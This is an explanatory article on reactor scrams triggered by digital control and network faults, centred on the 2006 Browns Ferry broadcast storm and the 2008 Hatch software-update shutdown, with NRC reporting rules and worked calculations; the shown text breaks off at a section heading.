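# Spurious reactor shutdowns caused by digital instrumentation and plant network faults

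## What counts as a spurious reactor shutdown?

A spurious reactor shutdown is one that begins with a fault in equipment or data, when conditions in the reactor itself don't require a shutdown. The fault may be a broken sensor, a frozen controller or an overloaded data network. It can also be in a non-digital part, such as a breaker or relay. The two best-known digital cases are both from the United States. Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama shut down in 2006 after network traffic stopped two large pumps, and Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia shut down in 2008 after a software update.

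Whether anything was wrong with the reactor can be a hard test to apply, because a fault elsewhere in the plant can cause a real problem in the reactor within seconds. The shutdown that follows is then correct. Explaining how this happens requires some background on how reactors shut down and what triggers them to do so.

### How a scram works

A reactor makes heat by fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing heat and more neutrons. Some of those neutrons split other nuclei, and the reactor is critical when this chain reaction sustains itself. Control rods absorb neutrons, so when all of them enter the core at once, the chain reaction dies away within seconds. This rapid shutdown is called a scram, or reactor trip. The *Scram* glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees American reactors, covers both automatic shutdowns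 and those an operator starts by hand.

A scram stops fission, but the fragments of split nuclei keep decaying. Just after shutdown they still give off roughly six or seven per cent of the heat produced at full power, so the fuel still needs cooling. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 30, 2024* (2024) describes a routine case in which a reactor tripped automatically from 94 per cent power after electrical trouble tripped its turbine. The plant then removed the decay heat through its auxiliary feedwater and steam dump systems. Even an uneventful scram relies on other equipment, which can also fail.

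Browns Ferry and Hatch both have boiling-water reactors, in which the cooling water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. A condenser then turns the steam back into water, and feedwater pumps return it to the vessel. If the pumps return less water than the core boils away, the water level falls, and without correction the fuel would eventually be uncovered.

Recirculation pumps drive water through the core, and their speed affects the reactor's power. Faster flow sweeps steam bubbles out of the core, leaving more liquid water to slow neutrons down. Slow neutrons cause fission more readily, so power rises when the pumps speed up and falls when they slow down. If both pumps stop, power drops a good deal on its own, but the reactor may settle at a combination of low flow and fairly high power in which the power can start to swing up and down.

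Instruments continuously measure quantities such as water level, pressure and neutron flux. For the important ones, engineers fix a setpoint, the measured value at which an automatic action starts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the water normally stands 90 centimetres above a reference mark and the setpoint for a low-level scram is 30 centimetres. A transmitter converts the level into an electrical signal, and logic circuits compare that signal with the setpoint. When the signal falls to the equivalent of 30 centimetres, the circuits cut the current to a set of valves, and water under high pressure drives the control rods into the core. Several channels measure the level, and more than one must show that it is low before this happens. The setpoint leaves a wide margin, so the fuel is still well under water when the rods go in. But the logic acts on the signal rather than the water level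 itself, so a falsely low signal can trigger a scram when the level is normal.

### Protection, control and the move to digital equipment

Everything in that chain, from transmitter to valves, belongs to the protection system, which compares measurements with limits and shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses its limit. During normal operation, the protection system takes no action and the control system runs the plant. Its feedwater controller continually adjusts the flow of water to hold the level near 90 centimetres, and other controllers run the recirculation pumps and the turbine valves.

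Plants class the protection system as safety equipment, along with emergency cooling pumps and other equipment that must meet strict requirements for quality, testing and independence. Most of the control system falls outside that class because the protection system backs it up, so a control failure should not be able to endanger anyone. This arrangement protects the public but does little to keep the plant running. A feedwater controller, for example, has no connection to the control rods, but it will still cause a scram if it supplies too little water to the reactor vessel.

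Older plants did all this with analogue equipment, which represents a measurement as a voltage or current and processes it in fixed circuits. Digital equipment converts the measurement into numbers and processes them with software. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), requested by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that analogue systems had worked satisfactorily but were ageing, and that vendors were gradually discontinuing spare parts. Digital electronics hardly drift out of calibration, handle and store far more data than analogue equipment, and can test themselves. The study also warned that they can fail in new ways, and one of its main technical concerns was that a software fault could disable several devices at once.

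Plants installed networks along with the computers. An analogue signal typically needs its own pair of wires, whereas digital controllers can exchange thousands of values over a shared cable. This lets operators monitor and adjust pumps and valves from the same few screens, and lets engineers collect the whole plant's data in one place. However, controllers that are otherwise unconnected now depend on the same cable, and each may have to handle traffic unrelated to its task.

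### Three routes to a shutdown

In a false-signal trip, the protection system acts on a wrong reading. For example, a technician at the imaginary reactor, which has a setpoint of 30 centimetres, might load new calibration data with a scaling error into the level instruments. The channels then read 25 centimetres while the water is at 90 centimetres, and the logic scrams the reactor although the water level has not changed.

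A fault-induced shutdown involves a real disturbance. For example, if the processor in the feedwater controller freezes, the pumps slow down and the water level drops. At 30 centimetres, the protection system scrams the reactor. An engineer who looked only at the last ten seconds would find nothing spurious, because the instruments were right and the scram was correct. The fault occurred earlier, in a controller that the plant never classed as safety equipment.

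A shutdown also counts as fault-induced when a fault leads an operator to scram the reactor by hand, even if no measurement reaches a setpoint. At Browns Ferry Unit 3 in 2006, the drives of both recirculation pumps locked up and the pumps coasted to a halt. Level and pressure stayed within their limits, so the protection system did not act. But the plant's written procedure required a scram whenever both pumps stopped, because power swings can follow, so an operator scrammed the reactor.

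"Spurious" describes how a shutdown began and doesn't imply that shutting down was wrong. In the feedwater and pump examples, staying at power would have been a mistake.

### How plants report a shutdown

Much of the public record of these events comes from two kinds of report, both made by the licensee, the company that holds the plant's licence. One is the event notification, a prompt call to the NRC's operations centre. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires a licensee to report any unplanned actuation of the protection system while the reactor is critical within four hours. Actuation here means that enough channels have tripped to complete the system's logic.

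A Licensee Event Report is a written account of an event, due within 60 days of its discovery. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires it to include a narrative that an engineer unfamiliar with the plant could follow, each failed component's manufacturer, model number and, where known, cause and mode of failure, the safety consequences, the corrective actions, and any known similar events at the same plant. It is a much better source on the cause of a shutdown than a report made four hours into the event, when the licensee may know what tripped but not why.

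The requirements may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed in September 2026 to update non-emergency event reporting as part of a broad revision of its reactor rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

### Valid and invalid actuations

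Licensees also have to classify actuations as valid or invalid, though "invalid" is not the official word for "spurious". The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2013) define a valid signal as one that arises from actual plant conditions, or from measured quantities that meet the requirements for starting the system. An actuation is valid if it results from such a signal, or if somebody intentionally starts the system by hand outside a planned test. Any other actuation is invalid.

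An example of an invalid actuation occurred at Browns Ferry Unit 2 on 18 August 2006, while the unit was at full power. Staff had been testing circuit protectors on an electrical bus that feeds the protection system, and the bus was drawing power through a temporary transformer. Another protector detected low voltage and cut the supply. The same bus fed part of the logic that isolates the containment, the leak-tight structure around the reactor. That logic actuates when it loses power, so the reactor water clean-up system isolated, normal ventilation shut off and emergency ventilation started.

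The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 6, 2006* (2006) records that there was no low water level, high pressure, abnormal radiation or other condition that calls for isolation. The licensee therefore classed the actuation as invalid. The reactor did not scram. The licensee reported the event by telephone on 5 October, which the rules allow in place of a written report for most invalid actuations.

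The same NRC notification describes an event at Unit 3 the following evening, after operators had scrammed that reactor. Valves passing steam to the condenser closed abruptly, and the pressure disturbance made the water-level readings oscillate enough to reach a low-level setpoint, which caused the main steam isolation valves to shut. It classes this actuation as invalid too, even though a signal had reached its setpoint, because the actual water level had not changed.

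Neither event was a reactor shutdown, so an actuation can be invalid without any spurious shutdown. More importantly, a shutdown can be spurious even though the actuation was valid. When the frozen feedwater controller lets the level fall to 30 centimetres, the scram signal comes from what the NRC guidelines call "an actual physical system parameter that was at its setpoint", so the scram is valid. A deliberate manual scram is valid by definition. Of the three routes, only the false-signal trip is both spurious and invalid. If the reactor was critical during such a trip, the licensee must still call the NRC within four hours and send it a written report.

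The guidelines discuss a real case similar to the hypothetical one with the two pumps. A breaker problem at a boiling-water reactor stopped both recirculation pumps, and plant staff scrammed the reactor as their procedure required. The licensee notified the NRC, then withdrew the notification because it believed the event was not reportable. NRC staff disagreed, and the licensee accepted their view. Although a procedure required the scram, the event was reportable because it resulted from the unplanned loss of the pumps.

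A manual scram prompted by a false reading is the oddest combination. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*, an advocacy group's guide to reading event notifications, describes one in which operators manually tripped a reactor from 25 per cent power because of an indicated loss of vacuum in the condenser. The apparent cause was a faulty pressure switch. If so, the vacuum was probably fine, and the shutdown was spurious in the plainest sense. It still counts as valid because the operators meant to do it. The case also doesn't fit neatly into any one of the three routes, since it combines the wrong reading of a false-signal trip with a manual shutdown.

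The NRC staff's tentative view in the *November 20, 2013 ROP Public Meeting Handout* (2013), a discussion paper that sets out no formal position, was also that a system's safety classification has no bearing on whether its actuation is valid. Searching the records for the word "invalid" will therefore miss every fault-induced spurious shutdown, including the one at Browns Ferry in 2006, so finding them requires reading the causes.

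### Two opposite errors

The opposite of a spurious shutdown is a missed trip, a failure to shut down when shutdown is needed. Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey had two missed automatic trips within four days, on 22 and 25 February 1983. Each time, both reactor trip breakers stayed shut after receiving the signal to open, and operators had to trip the reactor by hand. The NRC's *issue 75 generic implications atws events salem nuclear plant* attributes this to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that open the breakers. Precautions against one error tend to make the other more likely. If engineers raised the imaginary low-level setpoint from 30 centimetres to 70, a real loss of water would cause an earlier scram, but so would a passing dip in the feedwater supply. Logic that actuates when it loses power, as at Browns Ferry Unit 2, has the same trade-off, because a dead circuit cannot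 block a needed action but a harmless power cut sets off the equipment. The NRC considered both errors when it wrote its reporting rule in 1983. The rule's stated premise, quoted in the NRC handout, was that safety systems should work when called upon and should not be challenged "frequently or unnecessarily". Designers generally lean towards tripping because a missed trip can damage the core, while a spurious shutdown interrupts electricity generation and makes a demand on the cooling equipment.

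## How did network traffic stop both pumps at Browns Ferry in 2006?

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps at Browns Ferry Unit 3 stopped because the computers controlling them had locked up, and operators scrammed the reactor by hand. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that runs the plant, concluded that heavy traffic on an internal data network had disabled the computers, and the NRC accepted this. Neither TVA nor the NRC could say where the traffic had come from, though some press accounts named a source.

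### The shutdown

Each recirculation pump has an electric motor powered by a variable frequency drive, which sets the motor's speed by changing the frequency of the current. Microprocessor-based controllers run the drives. TVA had connected these controllers to a plant network that used Ethernet, the technology most offices use to link computers by cable.

The NRC's *Event Notification Report for August 21, 2006* (2006) records the loss of both pumps at 11:05 a.m., with the reactor at 100 per cent power. Operators followed procedure 3-AOI-68-1 and scrammed the reactor, and all the control rods went in. The water level then fell to a low-level setpoint, which isolated several systems and started emergency ventilation. The feedwater system brought the level back to normal. Steam carried the decay heat to the condenser through valves that bypass the turbine, and no relief valves opened. TVA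 notified the NRC about three hours after the pumps stopped, while it was still investigating the cause.

The main public account of that cause is Information Notice 2007-15, which the NRC (2007) sent to US reactor licensees the following April. It records that the drive controllers had stopped responding, and that operators had to switch the control power off and on, then reset the controllers, before restarting the drives. It doesn't explain how a locked-up controller led its pump to trip. Drives commonly shut off when their controller fails, because nothing is then regulating the motor, and that may have happened here.

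This was a manual shutdown, and no protection-system reading was false. The water level dropped after the scram, because steam bubbles in the core collapse when the rods go in and the water takes up less room. Ten days later, operators scrammed the same reactor by hand because hydraulic fluid was leaking from the turbine controls. TVA's *Licensee Event Report (LER) 50-296/2006-003-00* (2006) on that scram describes a similar dip and the same group of isolations, and treats the dip as a normal response. The false low-level signal that closed Unit 3's main steam isolation valves also played no part in the shutdown, since it came more than eleven hours after the pumps had stopped, according to the NRC notification.

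Operators shut the reactor down manually in 2006, but losing both pumps can also lead to an automatic scram. The Times Free Press' *TVA Browns Ferry nuclear reactor shuts down after pumps fail* describes a 2014 case at the same unit, when an interruption in the power supply stopped both pumps. The water level fell by about 40 inches and the reactor shut down automatically.

The records give two figures for the reactor's power. The event notification lists 100 per cent, but in a July 2007 letter to two members of Congress who had asked about a possible cyberattack, the NRC (2007) wrote that operators had shut the unit down "from 40 percent power". Both figures are probably right, because the notification lists the power before the event began. Once the pumps stopped, power would have dropped within seconds although no control rod had moved, and 40 per cent is plausible for a boiling-water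 reactor in which water circulates only because hot water rises and cooler water sinks. TVA's report on the hydraulic leak has the same kind of mismatch. Its form lists 100 per cent, yet operators had slowed the pumps and reduced power to about 78 per cent two minutes before they scrammed the reactor.

### Why the reactor could not stay at 40 per cent

At 40 per cent power the fuel gives off much less heat than at full power, but without the pumps the flow of water has fallen even further. The water spends longer in the core and a larger share of it turns to steam, which makes the reactor slower to settle after a small disturbance.

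If the flow into one part of the core dips briefly, the water there boils more. As the extra steam rises, it lowers the power, so less steam forms. The steam already in the channel also resists the flow, which changes how much water enters at the bottom. These effects counteract the disturbance, but with a delay, because steam takes time to travel up the channel and heat takes time to leave the fuel. If the response is strong and late enough, it overshoots. Power then climbs above its starting point, boiling increases, and the cycle repeats. With the pumps running, water moves through quickly and the swings die away.

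Engineers measure this with the decay ratio, the size of one swing divided by the size of the one before it. At a decay ratio of 0.5, a 1 per cent swing in power shrinks to about 0.03 per cent after five cycles. At 1.1, it grows to about 2.6 per cent after ten cycles and keeps growing until another effect limits it or a scram ends it. Large swings can heat parts of the fuel faster than the water can carry the heat away.

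The NRC notice warned only that stability problems "may exist" at high power and low flow, and neither it nor the letter to Congress mentions any actual power swings at Unit 3. But the NRC generally doesn't allow plants to operate in this condition intentionally, and the notice adds that suddenly losing even one pump could cause the same problems. Operators still scram reactors for this reason. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 30, 2025* (2025) describes how operators manually tripped a reactor at 39 per cent power when its only running recirculation pump failed, 44 minutes after the other one.

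Some press coverage confused the loss of both pumps with a loss of cooling. IT World Canada, for example, reported that the reactor was not recirculating enough water to cool itself properly. The NRC said its concern was stability, and the feedwater system continued to supply the reactor throughout.

### How a broadcast storm disables a controller

Ethernet devices send data in short blocks called frames, which carry the address of the intended recipient. A device's network hardware normally discards frames addressed to other devices, so its processor never has to handle them. But a broadcast frame is addressed to every device on the network. The hardware has to accept it, and the processor has to interrupt its other work to read enough of the frame to tell whether the contents matter. For a pump drive, they usually don't. When there are too many broadcast frames, a condition called a broadcast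 storm or data storm, a device may respond late to commands or lock up.

A single faulty device can start a storm. The NRC notice mentions a case from another industry in which a device with a memory fault transmitted continually and locked up others on its network. A loop in the cabling can also start a storm, though the Browns Ferry notice doesn't mention a loop. A network switch, the box that joins the cables, copies each broadcast frame to all its other ports, so if two cables connect the same pair of switches, the copies circulate and multiply. Switches can run a protocol that prevents this by blocking the spare path. *When digital communications became safety-critical*, by the control-systems engineer Joe Weiss and Iadonisi, describes how staff at Hatch Unit 1 installed a replacement switch with that protocol turned off in April 2026. The resulting storm disrupted the turbine controls,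 and the reactor scrammed automatically about 40 minutes after the replacement.

The Browns Ferry network carried 10 megabits, or 10 million bits, per second. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes long. Another 8 bytes go ahead of it and a gap equivalent to 12 bytes follows it, so it occupies 84 bytes, or 672 bits. The greatest number of frames that can arrive in one second is therefore

10,000,000 ÷ 672 ≈ 14,880

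or about one every 67 microseconds. Now imagine a controller that needs 100 microseconds to deal with each frame. In one second, which is a million microseconds, it can handle

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

frames, and at that rate it has no time left for anything else. Yet 10,000 small frames take up only about two-thirds of the network's capacity. In practice, trouble would start sooner, because the controller also has a pump to run. If running the pump takes 30 per cent of the processor's time, the controller falls behind once more than 7,000 frames arrive each second, when the network is less than half full.

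The load on the controller depends heavily on frame size. The largest standard frame occupies 12,304 bits, so only about 813 can arrive each second. The same controller would spend about 8 per cent of its time on them even if they filled the network. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, recommends including unrealistically small frames when testing network equipment because they help measure how much processing a device does per frame.

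Frames that arrive while the processor is busy wait in a memory buffer. When small frames arrive at the maximum rate, the imaginary controller falls behind by 4,880 frames a second, so a buffer with room for 500 would fill in about a tenth of a second. Well-designed software discards the surplus and reserves enough processor time to control the pump. Otherwise, the software can crash, and the controller may stay locked up even after the traffic subsides.

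### What the tests confirmed

TVA staff tested the drive controllers on site and confirmed that excessive traffic could make them fail. The plant's 10-megabit network could carry enough traffic to do this. NRC staff then reviewed industry literature and test reports on how sensitive network devices are to heavy traffic, and found that these supported the results. The notice doesn't give the threshold, so the real controllers may have tolerated more or less traffic than the imaginary one above.

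Dale Peterson, who ran the industrial security firm Digital Bond, pointed out that the notice was ambiguous about the cause. The network might have been too full for legitimate messages to get through, or the drives' own network software might have been unable to keep up. Peterson thought most of the notice pointed to the software. The recovery supports this reading, since a controller that had only lost contact with the network would probably have resumed once the traffic cleared, without being switched off and on.

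Peterson wrote that upgrading to a faster network would have made the problem worse. On a 100-megabit network, up to about 148,800 small frames could arrive each second, and the imaginary controller could still handle only 10,000. Peterson also estimated that a quarter to a third of the controllers and other Ethernet devices the firm assessed had faults in their network software. That estimate comes from a company whose business was finding such faults, but it suggests that the Browns Ferry drives were not unusual.

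The tests showed that heavy traffic could disable the drives, but TVA had to infer that it did so on 19 August. Neither the notice nor the letter to Congress contains a measurement of the traffic that day. The inference is fairly strong, because a third controller on the same network, which ran the plant's condensate demineralizer, failed at the same time as the pump drives' controllers. Separate faults in all of them at once would be very unlikely. In its letter, the NRC called the identified cause "credible", which seems fair.

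### Where the traffic came from

The condensate demineralizer removes impurities from water returning from the condenser to the reactor. A small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) ran the demineralizer, and a redundant PLC evidently didn't prevent the failure. TVA considered whether the PLC had malfunctioned and flooded the network with traffic, locking up the pump drives, or whether traffic from another source had disabled both the PLC and the drives.

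TVA could not conclusively establish whether the PLC's failure caused the excessive traffic or resulted from it. Either could explain the simultaneous failures. Information from the PLC's vendor indicated that the traffic probably caused the PLC to fail. The vendor had an obvious interest in saying so, but the NRC notice contains no direct evidence against it. The case for blaming the PLC rests mainly on precedent. According to the notice, TVA investigated that possibility because failures of this kind had been documented in other industries.

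Several press accounts made the possibility sound more certain. The Register's *'Data storm' blamed for nuclear plant shutdown* (2007) cited the NRC notice in reporting that the device responsible "appears to be" the PLC, but the notice leaves the question open. The same article quotes a TVA spokesman, Terry Johnson, who didn't single out the PLC. He said that the network connected a very large number of controllers and devices, and appeared to be carrying more information than it could handle.

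The origin of the excess traffic was unclear, as IT World Canada reported. Its article quoted Eric Byres, an industrial security expert consulted on the matter, who suspected that the pump drives' own controllers had produced the traffic that disabled them. Byres said that a product with a known bug could generate enough traffic to cause a crash, and that he knew of at least a dozen incidents involving the same fault.

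Weiss (2007), in *Network Design and Testing*, suggested an overloaded switch, an errant device or a network scan by IT staff as possible causes, but stressed that the notice contained too little detail for a firm judgement. Peterson told The Register that even a simple scan for security weaknesses often crashed industrial controllers, and that this had happened during tests at an electrical substation. But there is no evidence that anyone ran a scan at Browns Ferry that morning.

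In July 2007, the NRC told Congress that it had not conclusively determined the source of the storm, though it and TVA had ruled out an outside source. The PLC remains a plausible source, but the public evidence doesn't favour it over the alternatives.

### Disconnection, then firewalls

TVA could prevent a repeat without knowing the source of the traffic. Before restarting Unit 3, it disconnected the pump drives' controllers from the network. It did the same at Unit 2, which had stayed at full power.

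The pumps evidently could run without the network connection, which had exposed them to faults elsewhere in the plant. When the hydraulic leak developed at Unit 3 ten days later, operators slowed the pumps and reduced power, almost certainly with the drives still disconnected.

TVA then developed a network firewall, a filter that limits which devices can communicate with a controller and how much traffic gets through. It installed one on each unit's drive controller and condensate demineralizer controller. Limiting the volume of traffic was at least as important here as keeping out intruders. If a firewall let through no more than 500 frames a second, the imaginary controller would spend at most 5 per cent of its time on them, however much traffic was on the network.

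Weiss seems to have doubted that a firewall at each drive would be enough, although a double negative makes the wording unclear. The doubt is reasonable, since a firewall at one drive protects that drive but doesn't stop the storm or protect other devices on the network. Weiss called for guidance on how to design, install, test and monitor industrial networks as a whole. The notice also recommended careful network design and control, and listed common contributors to such failures: adding incompatible devices, expanding a network without an overall plan, and neglecting the conditions that older equipment needs. It required nothing of other plants, whose operators could decide whether the lessons applied to them.

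The shutdown was short. The NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for August 20, 2006* (2006) lists Unit 3 at zero power the next morning, and by 29 August it was back to running steadily at full power. Tofino Security's *Case Profile*, published by a firewall vendor that used the event to promote its product, reports a two-day outage and an estimated $600,000 in lost revenue.

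## How did a software update shut down Hatch in 2008?

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch plant near Baxley, Georgia, scrammed automatically from full power because its feedwater supply had failed. Earlier, an engineer had updated the software on a computer on the plant's business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data on one of the plant's control systems.

Two public accounts cover the event. The plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, notified the NRC that afternoon. The resulting entry in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes what happened in the reactor but doesn't mention a computer, because the company was still investigating why the feedwater had failed. Three months later, Krebs (2008) explained the computer fault in a Washington Post article, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*. The article is weaker on the reactor's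 response, where it conflicts with the notification.

### From the business network to the control system

The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's primary control systems. Krebs reports that an engineer from Southern Company, the parent of Southern Nuclear, installed an update meant to synchronise the data on the two systems. When the updated computer rebooted, the control system's data reset.

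Monitoring needs data to flow in only one direction. Suppose a control system records a tank's level as 80 per cent, and an office computer keeps a copy. When the office computer restarts, its copy may be zero until it receives new readings. With one-way copying, the control system sends 80 again, which replaces the zero.

With two-way synchronisation, each machine also accepts changes from the other, so the program needs a rule for which value to keep when the two differ. If it keeps the newer value, it may copy the zero that appeared at the restart to the control system. A controller there could treat the zero as a measurement and respond as if the tank were empty, even though the tank would still be 80 per cent full and the software would have worked as designed.

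The real sequence at Hatch may have differed from this example. Krebs wrote that the reboot reset the data, but Carrie Phillips, a Southern Company spokeswoman, said it forced a similar reset in the control system machine. If that machine restarted, its valves and pumps might have gone to default states during startup, without any controller misreading a zero. Either version would explain why the shutdown followed the reboot.

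Phillips said the engineer didn't know that the software synchronised data between machines on both networks, or that rebooting the business computer would force a reset on the control side. So the job would have looked like routine maintenance on an office computer, with a short gap in the monitoring data as the worst likely result. Testing the update on an isolated computer might not have revealed the danger, because there would have been no control system to reset.

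Technicians at the company already knew that certain computers on the corporate and control networks had full two-way communication, which the company had discovered while investigating its cyber vulnerabilities. Phillips said it "had not implemented corrective action" before the shutdown. The article doesn't date the discovery, so the correction could have been overdue by days or months. It is also unclear whether anyone had warned the engineer. Even someone who knew the computers could communicate might not have known what a particular update would send between them.

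After the scram, plant engineers physically removed all network connections between the affected servers. This was more reliable than changing the software's settings, which a later update could reverse. It presumably also ended the automatic transfer of monitoring data, which was the purpose of the connections.

Firewalls that limit the volume of traffic, like TVA's at Browns Ferry, would have done little at Hatch, because a single small message can overwrite a stored value. A firewall at Hatch would have needed to stop the business computer from changing anything on the control system.

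### How reset data could stop the feedwater

Neither account identifies the valves or pumps that responded to the reset data, but the plant's layout narrows the possibilities. Condensate, the water that leaves the condenser, passes through other pumps and a demineralizer before it reaches the feedwater pumps. If a valve closes or a pump stops anywhere along that path, the feedwater pumps lose their supply and normally trip to avoid damage.

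The notification attributes the scram to a loss of "condensate feedwater", which suggests that the trouble started upstream of the feedwater pumps. The business computer's monitoring of chemical data also suggests this, because plants watch the chemistry of their condensate closely. One possible source of the trouble is therefore the condensate demineralizer, which had its own PLC at Browns Ferry. If a reset at Hatch closed the demineralizer's valves, the feedwater pumps would have run short of water almost immediately. This is only a guess, but it fits both accounts.

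A controller may instead have misread the amount of water in the condenser or a storage tank and closed a valve or stopped a pump in response. That might explain why the Post article says the missing data looked like a drop in "water reservoirs", which would be an odd name for the reactor vessel but a reasonable one for a tank that supplies it. The article would then be right that equipment misread missing data, as has happened at other plants, and wrong only about which equipment.

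Krebs attributed the explanation to a report filed with the NRC. That report was probably the Licensee Event Report, which was due by 6 May 2008. It can't have been the notification, which gives no cause for the loss of feedwater.

### Was the water level really low?

The notification records a real and fairly large fall in Hatch's water level. According to the Post article, however, the reset caused safety systems to "errantly interpret the lack of data" as a drop in the water that cools the fuel. That would have been a false-signal trip, with the water at its normal level.

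Water levels here are given in inches above or below instrument zero, a fixed reference mark about 150 inches above the top of the fuel. At 2:46 p.m. the level had fallen to 3 inches above zero, and the reactor scrammed. The level continued to fall, and at 35 inches below zero two backup systems automatically started pumping water into the vessel. The lowest level was about 60 inches below zero, which left roughly 90 inches, or 2.3 metres, of water above the fuel. The backup systems then restored the level.

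Part of the fall after the scram would have happened anyway, since the level dips after a scram even when nothing is wrong with the feedwater, as it did at Browns Ferry in 2006. The low point of 60 inches below zero therefore doesn't by itself show that the level was low beforehand. Stronger evidence is that, according to the notification, the level reached the scram setpoint because of the loss of feedwater and recovered when the backup systems added water. If the instruments had merely lost their data, adding water would not have restored the readings.

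The reset is also unlikely to have affected the protection system, which measures water level with its own transmitters so that a fault in either it or the control system does not disable the other. The company also reported the event under a category for valid actuations of safety systems. It filed the report about two and a half hours after the scram, early enough that the report may contain mistakes, but the only question it left open was why the feedwater had failed.

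Two remarks in the Post article itself fit the notification slightly better than the claim of a misreading. Phillips said the emergency systems had performed as designed, and Weiss said that what happened was "absolutely what the plant was designed to do". This is weak evidence because designers sometimes make protection systems treat a lost signal as a reason to trip, so a scram caused by missing data could also count as performing as designed.

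A rough calculation shows why the reactor had to shut down once its feedwater was gone. Full power at Unit 2 was 2,804 megawatts of heat, according to Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report* (2007) on an earlier problem with one of the backup systems. Turning a kilogram of hot feedwater into steam takes about 1.8 megajoules, so at full power the core boils away about

2,804 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1,560

kilograms of water each second. The larger backup system, called high-pressure coolant injection, can supply 4,250 US gallons a minute, or about 270 kilograms a second. The smaller one, reactor core isolation cooling, adds 400 gallons a minute, or about 25 kilograms a second. Together they could replace less than a fifth of the water boiling away at full power. Without a scram, the level would have kept falling even with both systems running perfectly.

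The scram immediately reduced the amount of water the core needed. If decay heat just afterwards was about 6.5 per cent of full power, it was roughly 180 megawatts. The backup systems supply colder water, which takes about 2.6 megajoules per kilogram to heat and boil, so the core needed only about 70 kilograms a second. The larger system alone could supply nearly four times that amount.

Hatch was therefore a fault-induced shutdown. The loss of water was real, and the protection system responded as it would to a loss with any other cause. In 1988, for example, the same unit scrammed after losing feedwater because of a deficient procedure, according to the plant's report, *Deficient Procedure Causes Loss of Feedwater Resulting in Reactor Scram* (1988).

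The rest of the shutdown was mostly uneventful. All the control rods went in, and no safety relief valves opened. Steam carried the decay heat to the condenser through the turbine bypass valves, and operators maintained the water level with the small flow of water that normally serves the control rod drives. Krebs reported that the shutdown lasted 48 hours. Weiss told the Post that utilities pay about $1 million a day for replacement power after such shutdowns, which would put the cost at Hatch at about $2 million.

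### The backup system that oscillated

According to the notification, the flow from high-pressure coolant injection, a backup system, oscillated until operators took manual control of it. All other systems functioned as required.

Steam from the reactor drives the turbine that powers the system's pump. In automatic operation, a controller compares the flow of water with a target and adjusts the turbine's speed. If the controller reacts too strongly or the turbine responds too slowly, each correction overshoots and the flow oscillates. In manual control, an operator sets the demand and the automatic corrections stop. The oscillations at Hatch abated when operators switched to manual control, which suggests that automatic flow control was involved, but doesn't show whether the controller was badly adjusted or the turbine was slow to respond.

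The NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) includes a violation involving this same system, dated 7 March 2008, the day of the scram. Water had twice entered the system's lubricating oil, and the plant had failed to remove all of it. The remaining water corroded the turbine's controls, and the unplanned repairs made the system unavailable. This corrosion may not have caused the oscillations, although corroded controls could well make a turbine respond slowly.

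Southern Nuclear reported in 2007 that maintenance staff had found water in the oil on 18 May that year. A clogged drain valve had let water from a small leak collect and flow past a bearing into the oil. Staff drained and flushed the oil system, replaced a filter and the turbine's electronic governor, and declared the system operable the next evening. The company also reported an earlier case of water in the oil, which it traced to a mistake in taking equipment out of service. These are probably the two occasions in the NRC finding.

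But the corrosion seems to have come to light two months before the scram. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 7, 2008* (2008) records that the plant declared the injection system inoperable on 6 January, after it failed a routine test. The NRC finding also cites the plant's internal condition report 2008100154, in which the first four digits are evidently the year and the last five appear to be a running count. Another finding on the list, dated 30 March, cites number 2008102274. If the plant had written at least 2,274 reports in the first 90 days of the year, it averaged 25 or more a day. At that rate it would have reached number 154 by about 6 January, the day of the failed test.

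The finding's date, 7 March, is probably the day an inspection ended. In a press release of 1 April, the NRC (2008) said it had carried out a supplemental inspection at Hatch in early March. A performance indicator for high-pressure injection at Unit 2 had worsened from green to white, the next level of concern, in the second quarter of 2007, and inspectors were reviewing the plant's response. An inspection on that subject would naturally have covered the corrosion, and 7 March was a Friday, a likely day for it to finish.

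Other entries follow the same pattern. The NRC (2007) told the plant by letter that it had completed a different inspection on 16 August 2007, and its list dates that inspection's findings 17 August. A longer version of the list, last modified in August 2008, includes a scram that occurred while workers were calibrating a recorder on the main generator. The condition report for that scram has a 2006 number, but the finding is dated 30 September 2007.

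The shared date is almost certainly a coincidence, and the finding concerns the failed test in January. Corrosion could still have been a cause of the oscillations in March. The plant had presumably repaired the controls by then, but draining and flushing the oil in 2007 had not removed all the water. Southern Nuclear apparently no longer considered the January failure reportable, since the NRC's *Event Reports For 03/04/2008* (2008) marks the notification as retracted, three days before the scram. The NRC rated the corrosion finding as of very low safety significance.

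Neither version of the list contains a finding about the scram or the connection between the two networks. However, the NRC withheld some security findings from publication, so inspectors may have criticised the connection in an unpublished finding.

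## In what other ways do digital faults shut reactors down?

In a digital plant, a sensor produces an electrical signal, an input card converts it into a number, and the number travels over a network to a controller, whose software adjusts a valve or pump. A fault at any of these steps, or in the equipment's power supply or settings, can lead to a shutdown.

Idaho National Laboratory found no international consensus on a standard way to classify these faults when it prepared the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026). Sorting the faults by where they enter makes it easier to see how far each can spread, though some events belong in two groups. The 2006 Browns Ferry event, for example, involved both excess network traffic and drive controller software that probably couldn't handle it.

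### Sensors and circuit cards

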